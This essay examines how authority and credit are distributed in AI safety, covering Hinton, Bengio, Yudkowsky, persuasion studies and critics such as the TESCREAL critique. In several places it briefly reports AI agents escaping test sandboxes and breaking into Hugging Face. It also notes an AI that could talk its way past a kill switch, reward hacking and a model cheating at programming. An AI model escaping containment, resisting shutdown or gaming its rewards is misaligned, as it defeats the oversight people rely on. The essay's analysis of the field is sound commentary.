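The names are not in order of signing. Bill Gates is missing from the archived copy but eighth on the longer list, so somebody must have inserted him near the top. The order also doesn't follow how long people had worked on the problem. Legg took up the subject after hearing Yudkowsky speak in 2000, but Legg appears 268 places above Yudkowsky on the earlier list, presumably because Legg co-founded DeepMind.

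The center made the same choice in its press release. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. It also highlights people who wrote standard textbooks, a former president of Estonia and the inventor of a technology for internet phone calls. It does not mention Yudkowsky or Christiano, but this is weak evidence of what the center thought of their contributions. The center wanted to persuade people who had never heard of AI safety, and a famous scientist who had recently become worried was more useful for that purpose than someone who had been saying the same thing for 20 years.

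### Respectability as a kind of founding

One of the seven meanings of founding is making a subject respectable, and Hinton and Bengio have a good claim to be founders in that sense. In 2007, Holden Karnofsky dismissed the arguments mainly because few experts endorsed them, and that objection was much harder to make after May 2023.

People who already worried about AI quickly used the new endorsements. A LessWrong page called *Social proof of existential risks from AGI* lists Hinton, Bengio and other prominent signers. The post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* expressed hope that the statement would move extinction risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming eccentric. One commenter thought people could now cite the statement instead of saying that Gates, Musk and Stephen Hawking agreed with them.

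Hinton and Bengio had also helped create the technology they were warning about, which Yudkowsky had not. Journalists and campaigners compared them to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Fortune (2024) mentioned J. Robert Oppenheimer and Albert Einstein when Hinton won the Nobel Prize, and the center's press release had already quoted Oppenheimer. Neither man fit the comparison perfectly. Bengio complained that a BBC headline described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said, although he did find the change emotionally difficult. Hinton told Zhao that he felt no guilt, because he had not known of the danger at the time and would make the same choices again with the same knowledge.

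It is hard to say how much of the field's new standing came from Hinton and Bengio. ChatGPT had appeared six months before the statement and alarmed many people directly. The press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, so the public was already worried. Russell had also been giving the subject academic standing for almost a decade, and thousands of people had signed the milder open letter of 2015. Hinton and Bengio therefore sped up a process that others had started. Their effect is clearest in government, since governments would have been very unlikely to choose a self-taught writer who was certain of doom to lead an international scientific report.

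### Old arguments under new names

The opposing view is that the Matthew effect moved credit from the people who made the arguments to famous scientists who repeated them. Recent coverage of Hinton offers several examples. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as saying that being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things. This is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the article does not mention Bostrom.

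Hinton also gave Zhao the usual example of instrumental convergence, an AI agent that tries to keep existing whatever its goal. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had both used it years earlier. Hinton then argued that a kill switch would fail because a smarter AI could talk the person in charge out of using it. Vernor Vinge had made much the same point in 1993 with a story of a fast-thinking prisoner who talks his way out. Hinton named none of these people, so a reader new to the subject could easily think the ideas were his.

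This does not show that Hinton took credit for them. Few people cite their sources in an interview, and he has said that others saw the danger first. As in Merton's account, the distortion comes mostly from an audience that pays attention to familiar names. Many early advocates also wanted famous scientists to speak for the field. They had spent years looking for eminent allies, and Yudkowsky signed the statement too, as the 277th name on its list.

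Earlier AI safety researchers kept some of their credit after Hinton and Bengio became the people journalists went to for a warning. In September 2025, more than two years after Hinton left Google and almost a year after his Nobel Prize, Kevin Roose wrote that Yudkowsky had "more or less invented" the field. People such as Omohundro, who have neither a Nobel Prize nor a reputation as the founder, probably lost more credit.

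The Hinton Lectures return some of the attention to less famous researchers. The committee that nominates speakers includes Hinton, Legg, and Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI evaluation group METR. The 2026 lecturer was Christiano, whose name had appeared 271 places below Hinton's on the original statement. In Toronto, he could present his years of work to an audience that may have come because of Hinton's name.

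### LeCun and the limits of eminence

LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign the statement. He led AI research at Meta at the time, and according to the press release, none of Meta's leaders had signed. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A leaky sandbox can explain how an agent escaped, but not why it then did harmful things.

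LeCun gave more of his reasons in Seoul on October 12, as reported in Korean in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that, outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces what people already know and is not smart enough to control humanity. He expects AI to improve gradually in many areas, so people would not suddenly face a machine with overwhelming powers. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. His strongest argument is the one about gradual progress, because it would give people time to find and fix mistakes. But this depends on progress being slow enough, and Bengio changed his mind because of the speed of progress.

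Michael I. Jordan, an eminent machine learning researcher at Berkeley and later in Paris, also dissents. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" was a science-fiction term and that it was very harmful for such talk to dominate public debate.

A two-to-one majority among the laureates does not settle the matter. The majority is small, and its two members are not independent, since Bengio drew on a talk by Hinton. All three also have interests that could influence their views. LeCun now runs a company, AMI Labs, and argues that AI needs a new kind of system, so he has a reason to stress the limits of existing ones. Bengio's nonprofit needs supporters who share his fears. Hinton has retired, which makes him the freest of the three, though his public role now depends on his warnings.

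Their expertise covers only part of the question. They know a great deal about how neural networks learn, which helps in judging what AI may soon be able to do, though Hinton and Bengio admit that they badly misjudged the pace of progress until about 2023. But Bengio concedes that nobody has data on whether people could control something smarter than themselves, and that thinking about this resembles social science more than the experiments he is used to.

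Juergen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who helped invent an important type of neural network, has complained for years that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun received credit for methods that other people had published first. His complaint challenges the basis of Hinton's authority. Hinton has said he never claimed to have invented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. If Schmidhuber is right, Hinton deserves less fame, but he still understands the technology, and his reasons for worrying about it are no weaker. Authority on AI's dangers also couldn't simply pass to whoever published first, since Schmidhuber is far less worried than Hinton.

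Hinton partly agrees with the complaint. He told Zhao that crediting one person is "nearly always nonsense" in science, and that AI might have arrived a week or two later without him. That estimate is probably too modest. In the same interview, he guessed that only about a hundred people in the world were working on such ideas 20 or 40 years ago. An average member of that group would have done 1% of the work, or about five months of the group's progress over 40 years. He was also answering a question about regret, and he would have less to regret if his contribution were small.

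Researchers no longer need to be eminent to get the public's attention. The "media darling of the moment" in September 2026 was Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, according to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Coxon had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic when he told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. His authority came from his recent work inside the companies, which neither Hinton nor Bengio had by then.

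## How prominent spokespeople shape the field's image

Yudkowsky had neither Hinton's scientific career nor Coxon's experience inside AI companies when people began to follow him. The German sociologist Max Weber called this kind of authority charismatic, and argued that it can last only by turning into authority based on tradition or formal rules.

### Charismatic authority

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's authority. Legal authority comes from rules and belongs to whoever holds an office. Traditional authority comes from long custom. Charismatic authority comes from followers' devotion to a person they regard as exceptional. Weber used "charismatic" neutrally, to describe only how followers saw a leader, whether or not they were right. His examples include prophets, war heroes and Joseph Smith, the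 founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a swindler.

In its pure form, a charismatic movement has no careers, salaries or fixed rules, and its members live mostly on gifts. It is also fragile. Weber thought a leader who went a long time without success would probably lose his authority. According to *Routinization* in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, charismatic authority also cannot directly survive the loss of the leader, so a movement needs an orderly way to decide who is in charge if it is to last. Weber called the shift to such an arrangement routinization.

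The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, introducing the English edition of Weber's book, wrote that the charismatic leader is always in some sense a revolutionary, who consciously opposes part of the established order. This can cause trouble for a movement that succeeds. Once its members hold university chairs and advise governments, they are part of the established order, and the qualities that attracted its first followers may embarrass later ones.

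Yudkowsky fits Weber's description only in part. His early supporters came to him because of his writing, and donors paid for his work. But MIRI pays salaries and has a president, Nate Soares, and Yudkowsky cannot give orders to researchers elsewhere.

Failure has also not weakened Yudkowsky's standing, contrary to what Weber would predict. In April 2022, in a post that some readers took for an April Fools' joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. He then became much more famous. This may be because he predicts disaster, so his followers can see each advance in AI as confirmation of his warning, even though it is a defeat for his campaign.

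Weber's theory explains why people follow a leader, but not why journalists ask him to comment. Reporters can go on treating a field's first leader as its representative after the field has outgrown him. Outsiders may then judge a large profession by someone whom many of its members have never worked with and whose conclusions they reject.

### What people quoted from the Time essay

In late March 2023, Yudkowsky published an essay in Time calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. He wanted countries to agree to it and be willing to enforce it, even by destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Soon afterwards, a reporter raised the subject at a White House press briefing. Few academics had drawn that kind of attention to AI safety, but Yudkowsky's timing also helped, because ChatGPT was four months old and the Future of Life Institute had just published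 an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Much of the coverage was about Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal. Within days, Vice ran the headline "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI". In May, a New Yorker writer quoted his lines about airstrikes and being willing to risk a nuclear exchange. In October 2025, Watkins (2025) described the proposal as "nuclear strikes on data centres" in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the New Statesman. Yudkowsky had instead proposed airstrikes, while accepting some risk that they would lead to nuclear war.

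Kevin Roose described Yudkowsky's position more accurately in his New York Times profile, writing that Yudkowsky would bomb data centers if rogue nations broke an international agreement. The agreement was the main proposal, but the Vice headline and Watkins's version omit it. Yudkowsky is partly responsible, since he brought up nuclear war in a magazine essay and could expect people to quote that part.

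### Reviews of the book and of its author

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, it will kill everyone on Earth. They want a treaty to stop such work.

Watkins reviewed the author more than the book. He described Yudkowsky's childhood, his fan fiction, his admirers and the death of his 19-year-old brother, and concluded that Yudkowsky was really writing about his own fear of death. He summarized the book's argument in a few sentences without trying to refute it, and wrote that he could not say whether AI would one day kill everyone. He mentioned Soares mainly for keeping Yudkowsky's wordiness in check. Soares has made the same joke, telling Roose that Yudkowsky "wrote 300% of the book" and that he himself had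 written "another negative 200%".

Kraus's (2025) Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, concentrated on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He thought the book left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which favored survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replied that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. His objections would apply equally if Soares had written the book alone. Yet even Kraus opened with Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post and ended with Yudkowsky's estimate, given to Roose, of a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

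Yudkowsky tried to make himself less of a distraction. According to the profile, republished by DT Next, some of his followers wish he were a more polished spokesperson. Before the book tour, he trimmed his long beard and replaced his golden top hat with a muted newsboy cap, which he attributed to "observer feedback". He also removed his erotic fantasy novel from Amazon at a fan's suggestion. Because Roose reported these changes, Yudkowsky's efforts to draw attention away from his appearance and fiction led to more coverage of both.

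Richard Ngo views Yudkowsky more favorably and thinks he is still the person best able to widen public debate. The followers who want a more polished spokesperson could agree. Someone who says what others consider unsayable makes it easier for them to say something milder, but may still be a poor choice to represent them once people are listening.

### Experiments on the messenger

Researchers could test whether Yudkowsky helps or harms his cause by giving people the same text under different authors' names. None of the studies of AI risk described below did this. The closest is Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, a set of surveys from April 2023 that tested seven articles and videos, each on 50 Americans. Two of the articles had appeared in *Time*, one by Yudkowsky and the other by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy.

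Reading Yudkowsky's essay raised people's average estimate of the chance of human extinction by 11 percentage points, the largest increase for any of the seven items. The other Time article raised it by about 4 points. Barten founded the Existential Risk Observatory, so the organization had no obvious reason to favor this result. But both articles raised readers' concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

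The 7-point difference may also be luck. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, two groups of 50 would differ by at least 7 points about 8% of the time by chance alone. The two texts also made different arguments, so the survey could not separate the effect of the author from that of the words. In an earlier round, reported in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the share of people who became more aware of the risk ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item.

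Before reading anything, participants in the April surveys named three events that might cause human extinction in the next century. Only about 12% mentioned AI, up from 7% in December 2022, even though the Time essay and the question at the White House had drawn publicity just weeks earlier.

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and a colleague showed introductory texts and talks to 28 machine learning researchers. The researchers preferred material by people in their own field and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear. But commenters noted that the most popular item, a series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, barely discussed existential risk. One suggested swapping the authors' names to see whether they affected the ratings. Gates replied that the two of them probably lacked the time, money and access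 to researchers for such a test.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field randomly assigned each AI expert one of four readings. Of the 111 who took part, 87 continued past this stage. Stuart Russell's text was the best liked, but Field found no significant difference in how far the readings changed participants' views. With about 22 people per reading, he could reliably detect only large differences, of about one point on a five-point scale. In the 2022 pilot, Russell's contribution had ranked below Steinhardt's and two others, so his prominence does not guarantee a warm reception.

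In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested scripts on groups of liberal and conservative Americans, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), these warnings were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. The second script replaced them with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" but gave no figures. It also changed other parts of the script, including an argument about how AI affects people, so the incident may not explain the whole effect.

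Research on other subjects offers clearer evidence that a message's source affects how persuasive it is. In a 2018 experiment on climate change, the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs attributed corrections of misinformation to different sources and found that the most persuasive were Republicans speaking against their party's apparent interest. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing views on policy if they thought an AI had produced them. Tormala, one of the researchers, thinks this is partly because people believe AI is unbiased and isn't trying to persuade anyone.

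In both cases, people seem to have considered what the messenger stood to gain. This may help explain the mixed reaction to company leaders, whose warnings can sound like a confession or an advertisement for a powerful product. Yudkowsky has no such product to sell, but audiences may count his book and his cause as interests too.

### Experiments on the message

The message may matter more than who delivers it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

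Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and have trouble relating to dangers unlike any they have experienced. If so, Yudkowsky would face much the same resistance even if he were more polished. But their method only compares messages with one another. A message that ranks last can still persuade some people, and a field may need a few dedicated researchers more than many mildly concerned voters. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that people already in AI safety are unusual in having responded to warnings of mortal danger, so the message that recruited them may be a poor guide to what would persuade others.

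A small study of the book's argument, presented by a different spokesperson, had more encouraging results. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people who heard Soares speak at Harvard and answer counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. The 89 people who completed both surveys raised their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from 50.5% to 56.9%. The average change depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

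- people who knew a little: up 12 points;
- people with moderate knowledge: up 10 points;
- people who knew a great deal: up 3 points;
- self-described experts: down 4 points, because two of the ten lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

The argument could have an effect without Yudkowsky there. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, the study had no control group, and the speaker helped write the paper. The event also included objections, which may be why the experts did not become more worried.

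### One voice or many

The public long associated psychoanalysis with one person, Sigmund Freud. He gave it followers, a vocabulary and worldwide fame, but people still judge it by ideas of his that many later analysts dropped. Climate science has no equivalent figure. Hundreds of scientists write the reports of the United Nations' climate panel, so discrediting one of them leaves most of the evidence intact. AI safety began closer to psychoanalysis in this respect and has moved toward climate science, especially since Hinton and Bengio began to speak out.

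A single spokesperson can offer a clear position that people remember and can argue with. Yudkowsky can also be blunter than most because he has no university or company to protect. Roose disagrees with much of the book Yudkowsky wrote with Soares, but thought the two might deserve credit for "putting their cards on the table" when so many statements about AI are bland.

The best argument for having many spokespeople is that different audiences trust different people. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults about whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. University and nonprofit researchers were among the most trusted, as were international bodies. Respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as academics. One in five respondents trusted nobody, and a more famous spokesperson might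 not change that.

Spokespeople also do not have to be famous. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI, including its risks. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said five to six months later that the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This effect was self-reported, and nobody knows how many would have changed their minds anyway. Still, a long conversation lets a skeptic raise objections, which a magazine essay does not.

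Having many voices also has drawbacks. Hinton's estimate of the danger is far lower than Yudkowsky's, and a listener may fairly conclude that nobody knows, which is a weak public message. Journalists can also choose the most dramatic speaker. Roose puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10%, and many researchers could have given him a similar figure, but a profile of one of them would have been less striking.

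Having more spokespeople also raises the chance that one of them will cause a scandal. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With one spokesperson, the field has a 10% chance of a scandal that damages its only representative. With five, the chance of at least one scandal rises to 41%, but the other four can usually go on speaking for the field. This helps only if the public sees them as separate people. If critics treat them all as members of one movement, a scandal involving one can discredit the rest, and having more spokespeople makes the field more vulnerable.

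## How critics judge the field by individuals and scandals

Personalization means judging a field by the character or conduct of individuals associated with it, as when critics let one member's scandal discredit a whole movement. This can be reasonable, depending on what the critic is trying to prove and how the person is connected to that claim. For example, someone deciding whether to trust an accountant's figures should care if the accountant has faked others.

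Critics of AI safety make four arguments of this kind, and each is sound under certain conditions:

- Refuting the field's best-known writer refutes the field if other researchers' reasons for concern depend on that writer's argument.
- Tracing an idea to people with objectionable views discredits the idea if it still depends on those views and would collapse without them.
- A member's wrongdoing counts against the field if there is good evidence that it happened, and if the field's ideas or institutions made it more likely.
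- A conflict of interest is a reason to distrust someone if the audience has to take that person's word and the interest favors what they say. It doesn't refute an argument that anyone can check.

### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, challenged Yudkowsky because they found no single argument that unified the AI safety community. They first objected to the evidence in the book he wrote with Soares. Its chapter on why AIs would have alien motives relies on an 800-word dialogue between two extraterrestrials and on stories about an invented company. An online appendix lists real incidents, such as a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" and a model that cheated at programming. Barnett and colleagues replied that such behavior is harmful but recognizably human, so it does not support a theory of alien drives.

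They also rejected the book's comparison between AI training and evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only through genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They thought a child's upbringing was a closer comparison, and upbringing predicts people's values fairly well. They also did not accept that engineers would get only one chance to align a superintelligence. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, which would give engineers time to find and fix problems.

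Their title refers to a more general complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares can count an AI's bad behavior as confirmation of their view and say that an AI that behaves well may be pretending. Barnett and colleagues compared this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office.

A reader reposted the essay on a forum for effective altruists, where some commenters disputed its details. One pointed out that training adjusts a network by a simple rule, which could easily fit into DNA, so engineers may have less precise control than the essay assumes. Another, who questioned the essay's choice of target, found the case for AI doom fairly convincing but thought it did not depend on AIs having alien preferences. In Bostrom's version, any superintelligence whose goals fall short of what people collectively value would be disastrous, even if those goals were quite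 humanlike. This commenter wanted critics to answer the best version of the case, even if they had to assemble it from several texts. Someone else replied that critics who improve an argument before attacking it may end up attacking a view that nobody holds, but agreed that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute the whole community.

Refuting Yudkowsky's argument for expecting a catastrophe matters more if other arguments depend on it. Suppose there are three such arguments, including his, each with a 20% chance of being correct. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is correct is 49%, and refuting his lowers it only to 36%. If the other two depend on his being correct, the chance is only 20%, and refuting his lowers it to zero.

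At least some of the field's concerns do not depend on him. A commenter cited a 1998 paper in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Barnett and colleagues themselves think this kind of "reward hacking" is among the more plausible future risks. A researcher who starts from such failures could accept nearly everything in their essay and keep working on AI safety. There has also been more evidence to cite since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The essay therefore works as a criticism of one influential book but cannot refute the field.

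### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the best-known argument from ancestry in their 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance people, and cosmists also want to settle space and re-engineer the universe.

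The acronym began as shorthand for the affiliations of particular people. At a live event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled that listing every ideology after each person's name had become "unmanageable". Torres gave the example of Bostrom, describing him as a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity, had close ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

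Critics make the link to eugenics through transhumanism. Torres described a first wave of eugenics, which tried to control who had children, and a second wave, which followed the development of genetic engineering in the 1970s and sought to alter people directly. In Torres's account, first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism, which later adopted second-wave methods. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the drive to build AGI is rooted in this tradition, and as a result racism, sexism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement.

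Old texts can show where an idea came from but not how common an attitude is now. Torres said at the event that discriminatory views seemed to "pop up everywhere" once they began looking. But a search of any large group will probably find some offensive statements, so a collection of examples does not show that such views are more common in that group than elsewhere.

*Whose Safety?*, which adopts Gebru and Torres's history, has better evidence about what the field neglects. Silva and Oduro stated beforehand which results would count against their expectations. They found that 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Their definitions of the two fields explain part of this gap. They also say that the field neglects racism because of its intellectual roots, but their data cannot show this. A safety researcher might ignore racism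 because of training, funding or the habits of technical conferences, without having inherited anything from eugenics.

Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, conceding that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives, yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as accepting them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they accept that many people working on AGI may not see the connection.

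The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* makes a broader objection, that a critic can discredit anything by inventing a category that groups it with enough bad things. This objection is too simple, because the TESCREAL category is not arbitrary. Bostrom and Yudkowsky belonged to several of these movements, and *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence through genetic selection. The objection is much stronger when critics apply the label to a researcher who joined the field after a computer science degree and has never heard of the Extropians.

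The main arguments for AI risk do not seem to depend on eugenics. Soares and colleagues' shutdown problem, for example, would be just as hard if nobody had ever proposed eugenics. The field's intellectual ancestry is more relevant to its priorities, such as how much present suffering people should accept for the sake of future generations. But Brennan argues that the disagreement with Torres is mostly about facts. People who expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years can treat it as urgent without any theory about distant generations.

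Gebru and Torres's paper also contains an argument that does not depend on the views of the field's founders or any other individuals. According to its abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This argument supports a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's, that companies should not be building such systems.

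### Bostrom's email

Critics often cite Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropians mailing list alongside the paper. Bostrom wrote it as a student, in a discussion of offensive ways of communicating. He asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of the blunt style he liked, and used a racial slur.

Bostrom published the email himself on January 9, 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. In the accompanying statement, *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it "disgusting" and said that it did not represent his views then or now and that he had apologized within 24 hours of sending it. He attributed some differences in skills and cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. He left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. He later added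 a passage from the August 10, 2023 outcome of an Oxford University investigation, which found that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere.

The apology does not settle the dispute with Gebru and Torres. Bostrom said he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but he favored giving parents wide choice in genetic screening and selection, including for some kinds of enhancement. Torres calls such views "liberal eugenics" and expects them to restrict freedom in practice. Bostrom and Torres disagree partly about what "eugenics" means and partly about whether parents would remain free to choose.

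Gebru also used the email against Yoshua Bengio, who had merely cited Bostrom when writing about rogue AI. She posted the email's text and said that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. The email would weaken Bengio's argument only if he had accepted some claim on Bostrom's word, or if the argument relied on the views in the email.

The email is more relevant to what the early community tolerated and who later felt welcome in it. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls discussing the subject "incredibly stressful" and says its writer does not plan to join any long debate in the comments. A community can lose good people this way even if its arguments about AI are correct.

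### Sam Bankman-Fried and the Zizians

A New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX had funded AI safety, of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. A judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Critics had already linked his downfall to the ideas he supported. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*, a January 2023 report on Bostrom, noted that Bankman-Fried had also expressed "die-hard longtermist beliefs".

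Brennan replies that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large enough movement includes people who do evil things. If one person in 10,000 commits a serious fraud, a movement of 10,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one, even if its ideas have no effect on anyone's honesty. But Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's most celebrated donors, so it is fair to ask whether its ideas encouraged him and whether its leaders should have been more suspicious.

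Caroline Ellison, who ran Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted that view. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to help them. Her testimony is still better evidence about the role of his ideas than his membership of a movement, but it points to an extreme form of utilitarianism, not to AI safety. To blame AI safety, a critic would also have to show that he committed the fraud partly to pay for AI safety work, which the jury did not have to decide.

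The Zizians were a much smaller group, named after a blogger known as Ziz. In February 2025, police in Maryland arrested Ziz and two associates on charges that included trespassing. Prosecutors had charged other people linked to the group over deaths in California and Vermont. In August 2025, SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that the group had originated among the Rationalists, broken away, and "allegedly" started killing people.

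Some prominent rationalists accepted that their community had played a part. According to SFist, Anna Salamon admitted that its gatherings had unwittingly been an ideal place for such a group to form. She thought Ziz and her friends had hoped to become "main characters" in the community's story and, when that failed, decided to be main characters anyway. Her account suggests a danger in telling people that a small group may save the world, since some will want a leading part. Yudkowsky said that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, some of whom turned out to be "genuinely crazy".

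SFist criticized the New York Times for not mentioning the Zizians in a long article about the Rationalists. The criticism is reasonable, because readers of an article about a community would want to know about a violent offshoot. The same criticism would make less sense for an article about whether AI could escape human control.

### What companies gain from their warnings

AI companies warn about their own products while selling them. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what their leaders had to gain, and noted that the two companies were also trying to shape how AI is controlled. In an opinion article published by Ara (2026), a computer science professor at Georgetown University argued that fear of extinction lets such companies pose as reluctant "stewards" of an inevitable technology and so deflect blame for the harm their products already do.

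A company's warning about its own model can work as an advertisement. This is a good reason for caution when the model is unreleased, because outsiders have to take the company's word, but it is a weaker objection once they can test the model themselves. The same warning can also alarm customers and invite regulation the company does not want.

Critics should apply the same standard to people who play down the danger. The professor praises Jensen Huang's moderation, but Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies and would lose business if governments restricted large training runs. The founders of Mechanize would also benefit if people stopped worrying about automation. They could all still be right. We also can't learn much from company leaders' interests about researchers at universities or at MIRI, who have no models to sell.

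### A statement about a company's conduct

In November 2026, a group of prominent people criticized Anthropic without treating the company as representative of the whole field. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

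People can check many of these accusations against the company's past and present pledges, research plans and lobbying without judging whether its founders are sincere. Others, such as the claim that Anthropic is making a "reckless attempt to amass power", are harder to check. But the accusations concern an organization that makes decisions and can answer for them, whereas nobody can answer for AI safety as a whole.

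The signers also disagree about the field. They include Nate Soares of MIRI and Rumman Chowdhury, a critic of AI companies' claims about safety. Constantin (2026) noted in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development known online as Beff Jezos, also signed. The Center for AI Safety, the organization behind the 2023 extinction statement, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too. Someone could therefore fully agree with the statement and still think AI safety is a worthwhile field, or sign it despite rejecting the field.

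### The assumption that admirers and critics share

Peter Thiel, once an important donor to Yudkowsky's institute, has attacked him as a symbol of opposition to science. In a talk on September 15, 2025, Thiel said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove in the 17th or 18th century, but in the 21st would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate activist] or Eliezer". The Washington Post obtained recordings of the talks, and Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* reported the remark.

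Thiel was describing a type of person, but his description does not fit Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to stop the race for superintelligence, not an end to all science. Gizmodo pointed out in reply that Thiel had helped launch Yudkowsky's career and that what Thiel called evil also threatened his own business interests. This reply also focused on a person, although Thiel had offered little else to answer.

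Thiel, the founders of Mechanize and the warmest admirers of Yudkowsky all treat him as representing the field. Anyone who says Yudkowsky invented AI safety gives critics a reason to judge the field by him. The Georgetown professor's article begins with Yudkowsky as a teenager and traces the alarming language of today's AI executives back to him. Its evidence includes Altman's compliment about accelerating AGI and a report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, led a weekly reading group on Yudkowsky's writing. An admirer could use the same facts to argue that Yudkowsky saw the future before anyone else.

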